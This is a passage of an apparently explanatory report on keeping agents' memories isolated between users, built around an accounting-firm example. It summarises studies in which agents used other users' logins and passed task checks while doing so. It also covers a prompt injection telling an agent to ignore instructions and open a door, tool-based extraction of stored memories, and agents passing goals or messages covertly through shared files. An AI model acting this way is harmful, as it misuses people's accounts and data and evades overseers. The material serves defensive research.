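Contamination occurred in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The researchers then tried a remedy that works when the agent saves an interaction. GPT-4o rewrites the interaction to keep the underlying task and remove the user's particular instructions. If it cannot separate the two, it saves nothing. The table shows the percentage of contaminated runs before and after this change:

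| Dataset | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 | 60 → 41 |
| eICU | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 71 → 33 |
| Slack | 83 → 0 | 20 → 7 | 67 → 7 | 57 → 6 |

The remedy worked well in Slack because the shared history there is only text. EHRAgent also saves code, and the convention often remained in that code. In one case, a user asked for the size of the change in a patient's respiration, ignoring its direction. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The rewriting step removed the user's request from the text but left the code unchanged. A later user who wanted the change from the first reading to the last received 26, when the correct answer was −1.

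Procedural conventions were the hardest to remove from EHRAgent's memory. A rounding rule may need only one function call, but a procedural convention can affect which tables the code combines, in what order, and how it counts. The agent also copied old code more often when working with MIMIC-III, because that database has 17 tables and its questions often require several of them.

These rates show what can happen once an unsuitable record reaches the agent, not how often that happens in ordinary use. EHRAgent's memory held only five records in the tests, and each search returned four of them. The researchers also made the earlier and later questions similar so that the search would find the planted record. The Slack tests used only nine conventions, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

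Contamination is harder for users to notice when it produces a wrong answer than when it produces no answer. With eICU, 98% of the contaminated runs ended in a wrong answer and only 2% in no answer. With MIMIC-III, 41% ended in no answer.

The accounting firm could make its reminder note safer by adding Orchard's name. But if Ana's assistant has also saved a script that calculates reminder dates, the script may still contain the number 30 after someone corrects the note. Yang and colleagues suggest three safeguards, which they did not test: tagging saved material with its user, task and scope, checking it again before using it for someone else, and writing new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old code.

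### True records under the wrong name

To file a record correctly, software must identify the user it belongs to. In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, Lum and Zhang (2026) report that while they were building a memory for several agents to share, the software mixed up the users of trials running at the same time because it used an agent's identifier in place of the user's. An agent that serves several people uses the same identifier for all of them, so that identifier cannot show whose request the agent is handling.

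They moved the decision to a central layer of the software. That layer looks first for a user identifier attached to the request, then for the most recent session, then in a list of identifiers it has seen before. If all of these fail, it uses the agent's own identifier. This keeps the system running, but it brings back the substitution that caused the problem. A firm with rival clients might rather lose a note than save it under a guessed identifier.

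#### When another user's login reaches an agent

So and colleagues studied what happens after an agent receives a valid login that belongs to someone else. They used AppWorld, a simulated environment in which agents work with apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo, and they separated three events. Exposure means that another person's login reaches the model. Misuse means that the agent acts in that person's account. Harm, as they measured it, means that the account changes. In their environment, the probability of harm is a product:

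Pr(harm) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(misuse | exposure) × Pr(change | misuse)

The researchers put 763 logins in one store and had each search return five notes. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the results included somebody else's login. Across 54 combinations of note style, query, search method and number of results, this rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only partitioning the store by user prevented this entirely.

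Misuse was rare under these conditions. DeepSeek Flash acted in another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described the earlier sessions they came from, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 never did so in 30 runs with the second kind of notes. A test that counted only exposure would have greatly overstated the danger.

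The results were different in a stress test that reproduced misattribution. The researchers replaced the user's login for one app with another person's, under a heading that described it as a record of "my previous sessions". They tested seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, on 35 tasks each. Every model used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of its runs. Sonnet 5 used it in 31 and changed the other person's account in 15 of those. Since exposure was certain, Sonnet 5's probability of harm was 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or about 43%. This is a lower bound because it counts only changes to the account, and not harms such as reading someone's mail.

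When the researchers supplied the user's own login, which had been missing, alongside the wrong one, misuse fell from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek and to none for Sonnet 5. A misfiled record seems most dangerous when the agent has nothing correct to compare it with. In the firm, the note about a cash shortage would be more likely to mislead Ana's assistant if Orchard's file contained nothing else about its cash.

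Checking only whether the agent completed its task can miss such errors. In 29 runs, agents passed the environment's official check while acting in another user's account. In one, DeepSeek used someone else's saved card to buy the earbuds the user had asked for, and passed all nine of the task's tests.

#### What an owner's name changes

The researchers then changed how the notes named the owner of each login. In one comparison, they used notes about earlier sessions that were identical except for the owners' names. Adding the names reduced misuse from 92 to one of 305 paired runs across the seven models. The form of the label mattered too, as results for two of the models show:

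| How memory presents the other person's login | DeepSeek Flash, misuse in 35 runs | Claude Sonnet 5, misuse in 35 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | 31 | 31 |
| No owner, with an instruction to use only the user's own logins | 13 | 25 |
| Correct owner in a tag at the end of the line | 23 | 28 |
| Correct owner at the start of the line | 4 | 3 |
| Current user wrongly named as owner at the start of the line | 32 | 30 |

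Putting an owner's name next to the login prevented misuse much more effectively than a general safety instruction. It also worked better than a tag at the end, but the researchers do not attribute that advantage to position alone, because the wording also differed. Some models needed less help than others. The tag eliminated misuse by Grok 4.7, which had used the unlabelled login in 28 runs.

The last row shows the limit of any written label. An agent that follows a label with the correct name will also follow one with the wrong name, so the name has to come from an authenticated session, not a model's guess. So and colleagues recommend using labels in addition to separate stores.

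Labels can also reduce performance. When memory held only the user's own logins, notes that named the owner in a sentence lowered each model's score by three to five tasks. Agents often looked up the password again instead of relying on the note. They relied on a plain record that began with the owner's name about as much as on an unlabelled one.

All of these results come from one simulated environment, and the stress test was deliberately set up to be risky. They show that the wording of a record can affect what an agent does with it, but they don't measure how often deployed agents enter the wrong account.

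### What summaries leave out

Summarising can produce all three failures when it drops a note's source. Suppose the firm has a model turn the assistants' notes into a playbook for new agents. "Orchard wants payment reminders to go out after 30 days" might become "Send payment reminders after 30 days". The note about Orchard's bid might become "Hospital catering contracts go for about £4.2 million a year". That sentence looks like general market knowledge, and a search for Orchard's name would not find it, but Pine could still use the figure to undercut Orchard.

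The software can lose a record's owner even when the summary keeps every name. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes such a bug in a memory system that extracts facts from stored conversations. In the paper's example, Alice's agent stores the message "I am meeting Mallory at 3pm at the Whitebridge." The system extracts the fact that Alice is meeting Mallory there and saves it as a new record with a blank owner field. It treats records with no owner as shared, so any agent can read this one.

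The developers found the bug before it exposed any outside user's data and fixed it with one line that copies the owner from the original. The same mistake can happen wherever software creates a new record without noting whom it is acting for. Lum and Zhang chose a safer default, which treats a record as private if its sharing policy is missing or malformed.

Copying the owner from a source to its summary works when there is only one source. A playbook drawn from Ana's and Ben's notes has at least two, and neither owner alone can decide who may read it. Lin and colleagues argue that a summary needs its own check before release, covering all the records that contributed to it. The strictest version of this check would allow only readers who are entitled to every source. Neither Ana's assistant nor Ben's could then read the playbook, and Bell–LaPadula creates the same obstacle for the notes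 about the filing portal. The firm would do better to choose suitable notes first and summarise only those.

Repairing a summary afterwards is harder. In one experiment, So and colleagues gave a language model a list of users and asked it to identify the owners of unnamed login notes. It identified the owners of 69% of the notes, but of none in which the username was a phone number. Once the name is gone, the remaining text may not show whose note it is.

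In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran matched pairs of multi-agent conversations, one with toxic material in its history and one with neutral material. Summaries of the toxic history often looked harmless to standard toxicity detectors, but they kept enough of the hostile framing to make the agents' later messages more toxic than those in the neutral conversations. Cleaning the history before summarising it greatly reduced this effect, but cleaning only the finished summary could leave it in place.

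Those experiments did not test confidential information, so they support the point about client secrets only by analogy. The mechanism could plausibly be similar. A filter that looks for clients' names or the word "confidential" would catch the original note about Orchard's bid, but not the sentence about the price of hospital catering contracts. Yang and colleagues' problem with saved code is similar, since in both cases a cleaning step removed the visible sign of a problem and left the part that influenced the agent.

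A summary could also turn the visitor's claim about a new bank account into an apparent fact. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training cannot reliably solve such problems, because a language model processes instructions and data in the same way. They want provenance that nobody can forge, and software outside the model that enforces the rules. The experiments with owner labels suggest that a model can often use plain-text provenance well. But wrong labels misled the models just as effectively, which supports keeping the authoritative record where the model cannot rewrite it.

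### Exposures in deployed products

Companies have reported that their AI products accidentally exposed one customer's data to another, though the fault may lie in ordinary software and not in the model or its memory. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, OpenAI's notice, traced the fault to a bug in an open-source library that connected the company's servers to a cache, a temporary store for quick access. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection, and the next person to use it might receive that reply.

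OpenAI wrote that the bug might also have exposed payment details, such as names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The company fixed the library and added checks that cached data belongs to the user who requested it, much like the third measure in MemLeak.

In a more recent case, access control failed. In June 2025, the project-management software company Asana told customers that a bug in its MCP server might have exposed their data to other organisations using the server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect AI assistants to outside tools and data. Asana had launched the server in May and took it offline after discovering the bug. Separate memories for each customer's assistant would not have prevented this, because any exposed data would have reached the assistants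 through a tool that all the customers shared.

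## What isolation means and where it is enforced

The strictest definition of isolation is non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. For agents' memories, it requires that changing one agent's private notes doesn't change anything another agent observes. Memory products generally offer weaker isolation, and its reliability depends on where the software enforces it.

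### Non-interference

We can compare two runs of the accounting firm's system. In the first, Ana's assistant has a note that Orchard will bid £4.2 million. In the second, the note gives a different figure, or there are no notes. Ben's assistant starts with the same memory and receives the same request in both runs. If what it observes differs between the runs, Ana's notes have interfered with it.

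In symbols, let A and A′ be two versions of Ana's private memory, B be Ben's memory, and x be Ben's request. Write O for everything that Ben's assistant observes. Non-interference requires

O(A, B, x) = O(A′, B, x)

for every A, A′, B and x. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so in practice each side is a set of probabilities, and the two sets must match. "Everything" includes the retrieved notes and their order, any error messages, and how long a search takes.

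The requirement applies in one direction at a time. If Ana's notes cannot affect Ben's assistant, the assistant cannot learn Orchard's secrets from the notes, and the notes cannot steer its work. Ben's notes might still affect Ana's assistant, so the firm would need the same guarantee in reverse.

Memory services usually aim for a weaker rule. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* calls retrieval "scope-sound" if

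w ∈ r ⇒ auth(a, s, G)

Here r is the set of search results, w is a record in it, a is the agent that searched, s is the record's scope, and G is the policy. Under this rule, an agent receives a record only if the policy entitles it to that record. Withheld records may still change how many results come back or how long the search takes, and the rule does not cover these effects. A search can therefore be scope-sound and still violate non-interference.

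### Why real systems promise less

Agents that share equipment affect one another. MemClaw, the memory service examined in the same paper, accepts at most ten writes a second from each customer account. If Ana's and Ben's assistants use one account, a burst of notes from hers could make the service reject a note from his. The researchers hit this limit, and some of their early test runs lost records. Reserving a fixed share of capacity for each agent would prevent the problem, but much of that capacity would go unused.

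Avoiding duplicate records can also connect users. According to Neo4j's *Associate memory with users and select scoped reads*, its agent-memory software may by default reuse another user's stored preference and link both users to it. If Orchard and Pine both want invoices by email, they could share a record. Replacing it when Orchard switches to paper would then affect Pine, even though neither client's assistant had read anything confidential.

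Strict non-interference would also rule out effects that people want or cannot avoid. Ana's assistant could not share its tip about the filing portal, and if it booked a meeting room, Ben's assistant would still have to see the room as free. Developers therefore protect particular routes, such as searches and files, and leave others open. The agent's own use of outside tools often stays open. In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this route to extract notes from memories that were properly separated by user.

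### Separate state for each user in SEAgent

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, offer a formal argument for non-interference between users. Their framework, SEAgent, tracks how information moves among users, agents, tools and databases, and blocks tool calls that break a policy. For each user u it keeps a separate state:

S_u = (C_u, T_u, R_u, G_u, M_u)

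C_u is the agent's context, T_u the set of actions it requests, R_u the set of responses, G_u a graph of the information flows, and M_u the memory. SEAgent clears the context and the graph after each round of work. When the next request arrives, a language model selects relevant entries from the user's history, and the software restores them with a record of where they came from. The model may select the wrong entries, but only from the user's own history. In a system with several agents, each agent also has its own history.

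Suppose that Orchard's data changes in Ana's state. The argument that nothing changes for Ben has three steps:

1. Ben's context and memory contain only material from his own sessions, so they stay the same.
2. The agent's actions and responses depend on that context and memory, so they stay the same too.
3. The software builds Ben's graph from his actions and memory, so the graph does not change either.

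The next round starts from the same state, and the argument repeats.

Shared tools leave a gap in this argument, because the formal state does not include the data behind them. If Ana's assistant adds an appointment to the firm's calendar, Ben's assistant may get a different answer the next time it checks, and that answer enters his context. The argument holds only if the tools also isolate users from one another. It also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. If the model samples words at random, independently for each user, the conclusion still holds for the probabilities of its outputs.

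Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent against other attacks, such as malicious instructions in tool results, but relied on the formal argument to show that it isolates users from each other. It also matters whether state is separated by user or by client. If Ana served two clients, separation by user would keep both clients' notes in one state, so the firm would need a separate state for each client.

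### Five places to enforce isolation

The firm could keep Orchard's and Pine's notes apart at five levels, ordered here roughly from strongest to weakest, because each later level depends on more software working correctly on every read. A careful setup at a weaker level can still separate the notes better than a careless one at a stronger level, and the firm can combine several levels.

#### Separate machines or processes

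If Ana's assistant runs on one machine and Ben's on another, a search with a missing filter cannot return Pine's notes to Ana, because they are not on her machine. This separation fails if both machines mount the same folder, send backups to a place both can read, or use a tool that does not keep its customers' data separate. Separate processes on one machine give less protection and need different system accounts or a sandbox, since two programs running under the same account can usually open the same files.

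OpenClaw shows how much agents can still have in common inside one process. It runs them in a program called a gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-agent routing*, each agent has its own:

- workspace, which holds its files, instructions and notes
- state directory, which holds its logins and settings
- session store, which holds its chat history

The workspace is only the agent's starting folder. Unless the operator turns on sandboxing, an agent can reach other parts of the machine by giving a full file path. Plugins may also keep their own stores, and adding a second agent does not automatically split them. For example, the Memory Wiki plugin, which compiles knowledge into a wiki, uses one vault for all agents until the operator changes a setting.

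Agents can also share logins. If an agent's login has expired and OpenClaw cannot renew it, OpenClaw may use the matching login from another agent that the operator has designated as the source. An operator who wants separate accounts has to sign in separately for each agent.

By default, direct chats with one agent share the same main session, even when they come from different people, so OpenClaw advises using one agent per person for true isolation. This matters for the firm because its website agent talks to many strangers. Agents can also read one another's sessions by default, so OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for strict separation.

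#### Separate stores and credentials

The firm could instead give each client its own database, with a password that works only for that database. The assistants can then run on the same machine, as long as neither can read the other's password.

Cloudflare's *Namespaces and profiles* describes a similar arrangement in the company's Agent Memory service. Each profile is for one person, agent, team or other entity and has its own memories and search indexes. A namespace groups related profiles. The firm might have one namespace for its clients, with profiles for Orchard and Pine. A search of Orchard's profile would not cover Pine's notes, so it would not have to rank them or filter them out. Cloudflare promises that no data crosses these boundaries, but that describes the design and is not a test result.

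This arrangement fails if the software opens the wrong store or uses a key that opens too many. Suppose the software chooses a profile from the client names in a request. If Ben asks for "a proposal that can beat Orchard's", it might run a correct search on the wrong profile, Orchard's. The software should instead choose the profile based on Ben's authenticated session, and his assistant's credentials should not work for Orchard's profile. If one key opened every profile, isolation would depend on the application choosing the right one.

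#### Namespaces in one store

A namespace can also be a labelled section of a shared store. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* describes how this works in Amazon's AgentCore Memory. A developer writes a template such as "/support-agent/{actorId}/preferences", and the software fills in the identifier when it reads or writes. The accounting firm could use "/clients/orchard/notes" and "/clients/pine/notes".

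The typical fault is a wrong namespace. The software might insert Pine's identifier while working for Orchard, or omit the identifier and search everything under "/clients/". AWS therefore adds an access policy to the role each agent runs under. The policy lists the namespaces the agent may use, and the service denies requests for any other, including those caused by errors in the agent's code.

This second check works only if the roles are narrow enough. If all the accountants' assistants ran under one role with access to "/clients/", the policy would allow Ana's assistant to read Pine's notes. AWS recommends a separate role for each agent and tells operators to treat access across partitions as an exception that requires an explicit grant.

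AWS also suggests a way to detect altered notes. The software uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each note when storing it, then recalculates the code when reading the note. If the two codes differ, the note has changed. This check doesn't detect notes that were already false when stored, so the website visitor's false bank details would pass.

#### Ownership filters on queries

Ownership filters add a condition such as "client = Orchard" to every search of a shared collection. They are easy to add, but a single search function that lacks the condition can return other clients' data.

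Neo4j documents an isolation fault in its own software. The semantic message search accepts a session identifier but ignores it when the software connects over Bolt, the database's network protocol. The "multi_tenant" setting requires a user identifier for certain writes but does not limit every read to that user. Neo4j recommends separate databases for customers who need independent isolation.

A test could miss the fault if the records that should be filtered out are unrelated to the query. A search for catering contracts will probably not return a gardening record, with or without a filter. Neo4j advises testers to add records from other sessions that rank highly for the query. In the firm's case, a tester could store an almost exact copy of Ana's query under Pine's name. If Ana's search returns the copy, the filter does not work.

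Mem0's *Entity-Scoped Memory* shows how the rules for combining labels can cause mistakes. A record can carry labels for a user, an agent, an application and a session. A search that names only a user returns only records without the other three labels. When a write names both a user and an agent, Mem0 stores a separate record for each, so a search that requires both finds neither.

An empty result protects confidentiality, but the assistant may take it to mean that the client has no notes. Other mistakes give too much access. For instance, a wildcard can extend a search to every user. If one assistant serves several clients, a search by the assistant's identifier could return notes from all of them. Weaviate's *Scopes* describes a similar risk in its memory service, Engram, where everyone in a project shares a topic unless the developer limits it by user.

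#### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction such as "Never use Pine's information when working for Orchard" is the weakest barrier because Pine's notes are still in the model's context. It fails whenever the model misinterprets the instruction, gives it too little weight, or does not identify a note as Pine's.

Training a model to resist malicious instructions does not replace separation either. Ji and colleagues tested one such defence, SecAlign, in a simulated smart home. They put two requests into one prompt. The owner asked the agent to read messages from guests, and a guest told it to ignore its earlier instructions and open the front door. The attack still worked often enough to be practical, although the researchers give no rate. Separate contexts would have kept the guest's text out of the owner's request.

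### Filtering before and after retrieval

Even when every search has an ownership filter, it matters when the filter runs. It can run before the search for similar records or after it. Elastic, a search software company, calls these prefiltering and postfiltering.

Suppose that Ana's assistant wants the five most relevant notes on the hospital catering contract. These are the ten closest matches in the common store, with their similarity scores:

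| Rank | Client | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pine | 0.91 |
| 2 | Pine | 0.89 |
| 3 | Orchard | 0.88 |
| 4 | Pine | 0.86 |
| 5 | Pine | 0.85 |
| 6 | Orchard | 0.83 |
| 7 | Orchard | 0.81 |
| 8 | Pine | 0.80 |
| 9 | Orchard | 0.78 |
| 10 | Orchard | 0.75 |

With a late filter, the software finds the notes ranked 1 to 5, removes the four that belong to Pine, and returns only the note ranked 3. With an early filter, it searches only Orchard's notes and returns those ranked 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Neither filter gives Ana's assistant any of Pine's text, but if the note ranked 6 corrects Orchard's bid, the assistant won't see the correction with the late filter.

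If ownership is unrelated to similarity, and a share p of the store belongs to the reader, a search that retrieves k records keeps about kp of them on average after filtering. According to pgEdge's copy of the documentation for pgvector, which adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, a search that considers 40 candidates keeps about four if the filter matches 10% of the records. Considering 200 candidates would leave about 20.

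Rival clients may do worse than the average, because Pine's notes take up many of the top results for the questions Ana is likely to ask. The share of records that match a filter can differ greatly between the whole store and the records near the query, so *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) proposes a way to measure this relationship between a filter and a query.

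The database determines how to carry out a query, so developers cannot always tell from the query when a filter such as "client = Orchard" will run, even if it is listed first. If the database uses one of pgvector's approximate indexes, which save time by not comparing the query with every record, the filter runs after the index search. The database can instead use an ordinary index to find all of Orchard's notes, then compare each one with the query. The pgvector documentation recommends this approach when the filter matches a small share of the records, and it would suit a firm with a few thousand notes per client. But *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* found that the database often used the approximate index even when an exact search would have found every match in about the same time.

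OpenSearch gives a firmer guarantee. According to its *Filtering vector search results*, the efficient filtering method applies the condition during the search and returns the requested number of matching records if that many exist. AWS advises developers of agent memory to filter by user before the similarity search and to do both in a single operation.

### What a late filter reveals

A late filter can reveal something about the records it removes. Suppose Ben's assistant has just stored the note ranked fifth in the table. Before that, the top five included two of Orchard's notes, and Ana's assistant would have received both. Now it receives only one. The search is scope-sound because it returned none of Pine's notes, but it violates non-interference because Ben's note changed what Ana's assistant observed.

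Someone could use this deliberately by storing five notes about a bank loan, searching for them in similar words, and counting how many came back. If only two did, three notes in the top five belonged to other people, who had probably written about a loan too. The count would not reveal the text or the client's name, but in a firm with few clients, the subject alone might identify the client. The risk is greater if the software also reports how many records it removed.

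Since version 0.8.0, pgvector can continue a filtered search until it has enough results or reaches a limit, as pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* explains. Searches can then differ in how long they take instead of how many results they return. If many of Pine's notes are close to Ana's query, the software has to look through more records before it finds five of Orchard's. The delay could in principle show that Pine has notes on the subject, but it may be only a few milliseconds, and network delays could hide it. If the search reaches its limit first, it again returns too few results.

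Relevance scores can reveal something as well when a search combines meaning with keywords. The cosine score depends only on the query and the note itself. Keyword searches, by contrast, often give more weight to rare words, using a formula such as

weight = ln(N / n)

where N is the number of notes in the store and n is the number that contain the word. If 10 of 1,000 notes contain "insolvency", the weight is about 4.61. When Ben's assistant stores another, the weight falls to about 4.51. If the software counts words across the whole store, Ana's assistant could see its scores change without receiving any of Ben's notes.

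Filtering early prevents missing results, but one client's notes in a shared approximate index may still affect which matches another client's search finds and how long it takes. With a separate index for each client, a search never processes another client's notes, so any remaining effects come from shared hardware.

### The MemClaw study

Only tests can show whether a service does what its documentation says. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, published in June 2026, tested MemClaw while it was running as a commercial service. Three of the five authors work for Caura.ai, the company behind MemClaw, and the same group built the test software, ArgusFleet. They reported several unfavourable results and published the test records, but this was not an independent audit.

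MemClaw divides memory into three levels. A tenant is a customer's whole account, a fleet is a group of agents within it, and each agent can also have private records. The researchers created one tenant with four fleets of six agents. One agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one shared with its fleet and one private. Each of the 24 agents then tried to retrieve all eight secrets, making 192 attempts in total. The policy allowed 28 of them and forbade 164. Of the forbidden attempts, 144 were for secrets in other fleets and 20 were for another agent's private secret in the same fleet.

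The researchers tried both ways of reading a record, by searching for its text and by looking up its identifier. They later ran a separate search test with 40 new facts. This table shows how often MemClaw returned records outside the agent's scope:

| Test | Returned |
|---|---|
| Search for the eight secrets, filtered by fleet | 72 of 164 |
| Lookup by identifier, using a key for the whole tenant | 164 of 164 |
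| Lookup in another fleet by a low-trust agent, before the repair | 1 of 1 |
| Lookup in other fleets by low-trust agents, after the repair | 0 of 36 |
| Search for the 40 new facts by agents in other fleets | 0 of 80 |

#### Search

Each search used the secret's own wording, so the secret should have been the closest match. The request also named the searching agent's fleet, which should have excluded secrets from other fleets. Search still returned 72 of the 164 forbidden records, or 44%. At least 52 of these came from other fleets, since only 20 of the forbidden searches were for secrets in the searching agent's own fleet. Search also missed four of the 28 records it should have returned.

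The paper does not break these figures down further, but MemClaw may have returned the fleet secrets to every agent and the private secrets to none, not even the agents that wrote them. That would fit the totals. The four fleet secrets were each forbidden to 18 agents, which makes 72 forbidden searches, and exactly four searches were by an agent for its own private secret. Other combinations would give the same totals, and the paper attributes the missed records to similarity ranking.

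#### Direct lookup

The second row of the table does not in itself show a violation, because the test used a key that covers the whole tenant. The software that held the key was entitled to all 164 records, even though the agents it was simulating were not. The result shows how much depends on the type of key. If the firm gave both assistants a tenant key, each could read any of the other's notes for which it had the identifier.

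To test whether MemClaw restricted individual agents, the researchers then used keys tied to particular agents. MemClaw gives each agent a numbered trust level that sets its permissions. An agent at level 1 may write to its own fleet, but reading from another fleet requires level 2. In another case of the confused deputy problem, a level 1 agent nevertheless retrieved a record from another fleet. MemClaw had identified the agent correctly, but the lookup code checked only whether the record belonged to the agent's tenant.

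The company repaired the code the next day by applying the scope filter that search already used. In a retest, all 36 attempts by level 1 agents to read from other fleets failed, and all 36 attempts by level 2 agents succeeded. The filter's true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, based on the paper's 95% confidence interval. MemClaw also began returning "not found" for forbidden requests, so that the reply does not confirm that the record exists. Nobody can now reproduce the original fault on the live service, so the evidence for it is the dated test and the researchers' inspection of the code.

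#### The 0 of 80 result

In the separate search test, one agent stored 40 facts for its fleet. Three agents in the same fleet and two outside it then searched for each fact. The agents in the fleet found the fact in 117 of 120 searches, and those outside found none in 80 searches.

This seems to conflict with the earlier 72 failures, and the paper does not reconcile the two results. The tests used different records, and the second had no private secrets. But both included fleet records and used the records' own wording as the query, so neither difference clearly explains the gap. The 0 of 80 result shows that the filter can work, but it does not invalidate the earlier failures. The search figures also predate the repair, which concerned direct lookup.

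MemClaw's own summary, *AI memory is a distributed-systems problem* (2026), is more favourable than the paper. It reports the 0 of 80 result but leaves out the 72 of 164, and it contradicts the paper by stating that search enforced the full scope rule.

#### Provenance and contradictions

The provenance test gave the clearest positive result. The researchers stored 50 chains of four linked records, each chain describing an incident from the first observation to the check that a fix had worked. They could trace all 50 chains from the last record back to the first and identify the correct writer at every step. However, the test software had added the links itself, so the result shows that MemClaw preserves a recorded history, but not that agents would record one reliably.

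The contradiction test checked whether new facts replace old ones. The researchers submitted 200 pairs of conflicting statements, such as "The service runs in region A" and "The service runs in region B." MemClaw marked the older statement as outdated in 98 cases. The main problem was that MemClaw rejects near-duplicates before it checks for contradictions. Conflicting statements can have almost the same text, so the duplicate check could block the correction. It rejected 206 of the 400 writes, partly because the test statements were so similar. In the 90 cases where MemClaw accepted both statements, it always replaced the older one.

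The firm could have the same problem with payment reminders. If Orchard changed its preference from 30 days to 45, the service might reject the new note as a duplicate and keep the old one. A duplicate check that covers other agents' private notes could also reveal what those notes contain, since a rejection would suggest that somebody had already stored nearly the same text. The researchers suggest checking for contradictions first, or making the duplicate check less strict for structured facts.

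Other researchers can repeat the tests, because ArgusFleet is open source and MemClaw (2026) announced in May that its whole engine was too. The company has since renamed the product Caura. A repeat should use more than one tenant, because all the published figures come from a single account. The researchers expect MemClaw to reject requests from other tenants but have not tested this. The firm would probably want this tenant boundary between Orchard and Pine.

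## What leaks even when memories are kept apart

Separate memory stores prevent one agent from opening another's notes, but information can still travel through other things the agents share. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes this problem for ordinary programs, and its account fits agents closely.

### The confinement problem

Lampson imagined a customer who runs a program, the "service", that belongs to someone else. The system already prevents the service from reading anything the customer hasn't given it. The service might still produce wrong results, but the customer would have the output as evidence. If the service passed his data to its owner, he would probably never find out.

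A service with a memory can simply keep the data until its owner asks for it. It can also leave a file where the owner will look, or hide information in the bill, which the owner has to see. It can even vary how hard it works the machine, so that another program notices the changes in speed. Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds:

- Storage channels are files and other records that the service can write and an outsider can read.
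- Legitimate channels are outputs the service has to produce, such as the bill.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load on the machine.

Lampson's strictest remedy was to forbid a program from keeping anything between calls or calling any other program. An assistant under that rule could not remember Orchard's filing date or send an email. He therefore proposed a looser rule, which lets a confined program call another program if that program is either trusted or also confined. To follow it, the accounting firm would have to know what every tool does with the data it receives.

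Even on separate machines, Ana's and Ben's assistants would probably share several things:

- documents, such as the firm's templates for letters and proposals
- tools, such as the office calendar or a currency converter from an outside supplier
- caches, in which a model provider keeps work it has already done
- the provider itself, which receives the text of both assistants' prompts
- people, such as a partner who supervises both accounts

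Agents without a memory tool can still pass information through documents. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and switched off their memory tool. Some of the agents passed the goals to later agents through shared files. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

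### Memory that leaves through a tool

An agent often includes remembered facts in its requests to tools. For example, when it books a medical appointment, it may send the clinic's software a health condition from its notes. Gao and colleagues tested how much a dishonest tool supplier could collect this way.

In the assumed scenario, a supplier offers a tool through a public marketplace and can change the tool's behaviour after people have connected it to their agents. The supplier cannot see the agent's instructions or open its memory, and the separation between users works as intended. The agent retrieves memories without the user asking for them.

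The researchers built their own agents and gave each a memory of 200 records from doctor-patient conversations. When users made 200 requests that called for the tool, the supplier recovered 80.0% of the records from an agent running on GPT-5-mini, 75.5% from one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 69.0% from one on a DeepSeek model. With only 20 such requests, mixed with unrelated questions, the supplier recovered 47.0% from the GPT-5-mini agent.

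In another test, the user called the tool once and then asked 200 everyday questions in new sessions. The supplier recovered 76.5% of the records, or 42.0% when the questions were less like those the attack anticipated. Records of personal conversations were somewhat harder to extract than medical ones.

Gao and colleagues also tested Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, with Mem0 as the memory, using test data and no real users. Across three scenarios on each platform, the supplier recovered between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records. They write that most of these results exceeded 50%, but only three of the six did. They describe how ChatGPT and Claude separate users' memories but attacked neither, so the study does not show that those products leak this way. The three models in the main tests are no longer current.

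A user might notice that something was wrong, because only 61.5% of requests in the 200-request test with GPT-5-mini received a proper answer. But the user could not tell from an error message that the agent had sent out its notes.

Two defences reduced the leak but did not stop it. The recovery rate fell from 80.0% to 32.5% when the agent was instructed not to transmit private data, and to 54.0% when a second model checked the tool's replies for manipulation. Both defences depend on a language model recognising text designed to deceive it.

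Gao and colleagues therefore recommend isolating memory by tool as well as by user. Software would label records by sensitivity and give each tool only the records it is authorised to receive. They did not test this, but it should work well for tools that need only a few specific inputs. A currency converter needs an amount and two currency codes, so the software can reject any request that contains anything else. The tool that sends Ana's emails is harder to restrict because it has to accept ordinary prose about Orchard.

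Lin and colleagues point out that permission to retrieve a note is separate from permission to pass it on. One system they describe, MemPrivacy, replaces sensitive passages with labelled placeholders on the user's own device before sending text to a cloud service. This would let an outside model polish a letter without seeing Orchard's bid. It would help less with a cash-flow forecast, because the model needs the number.

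### Influence that travels in files

A shared file can also carry instructions from one assistant to another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines this risk among personal assistants that have private memories and cannot message each other. Their users exchange ordinary files and ask the assistants to read, edit or write them.

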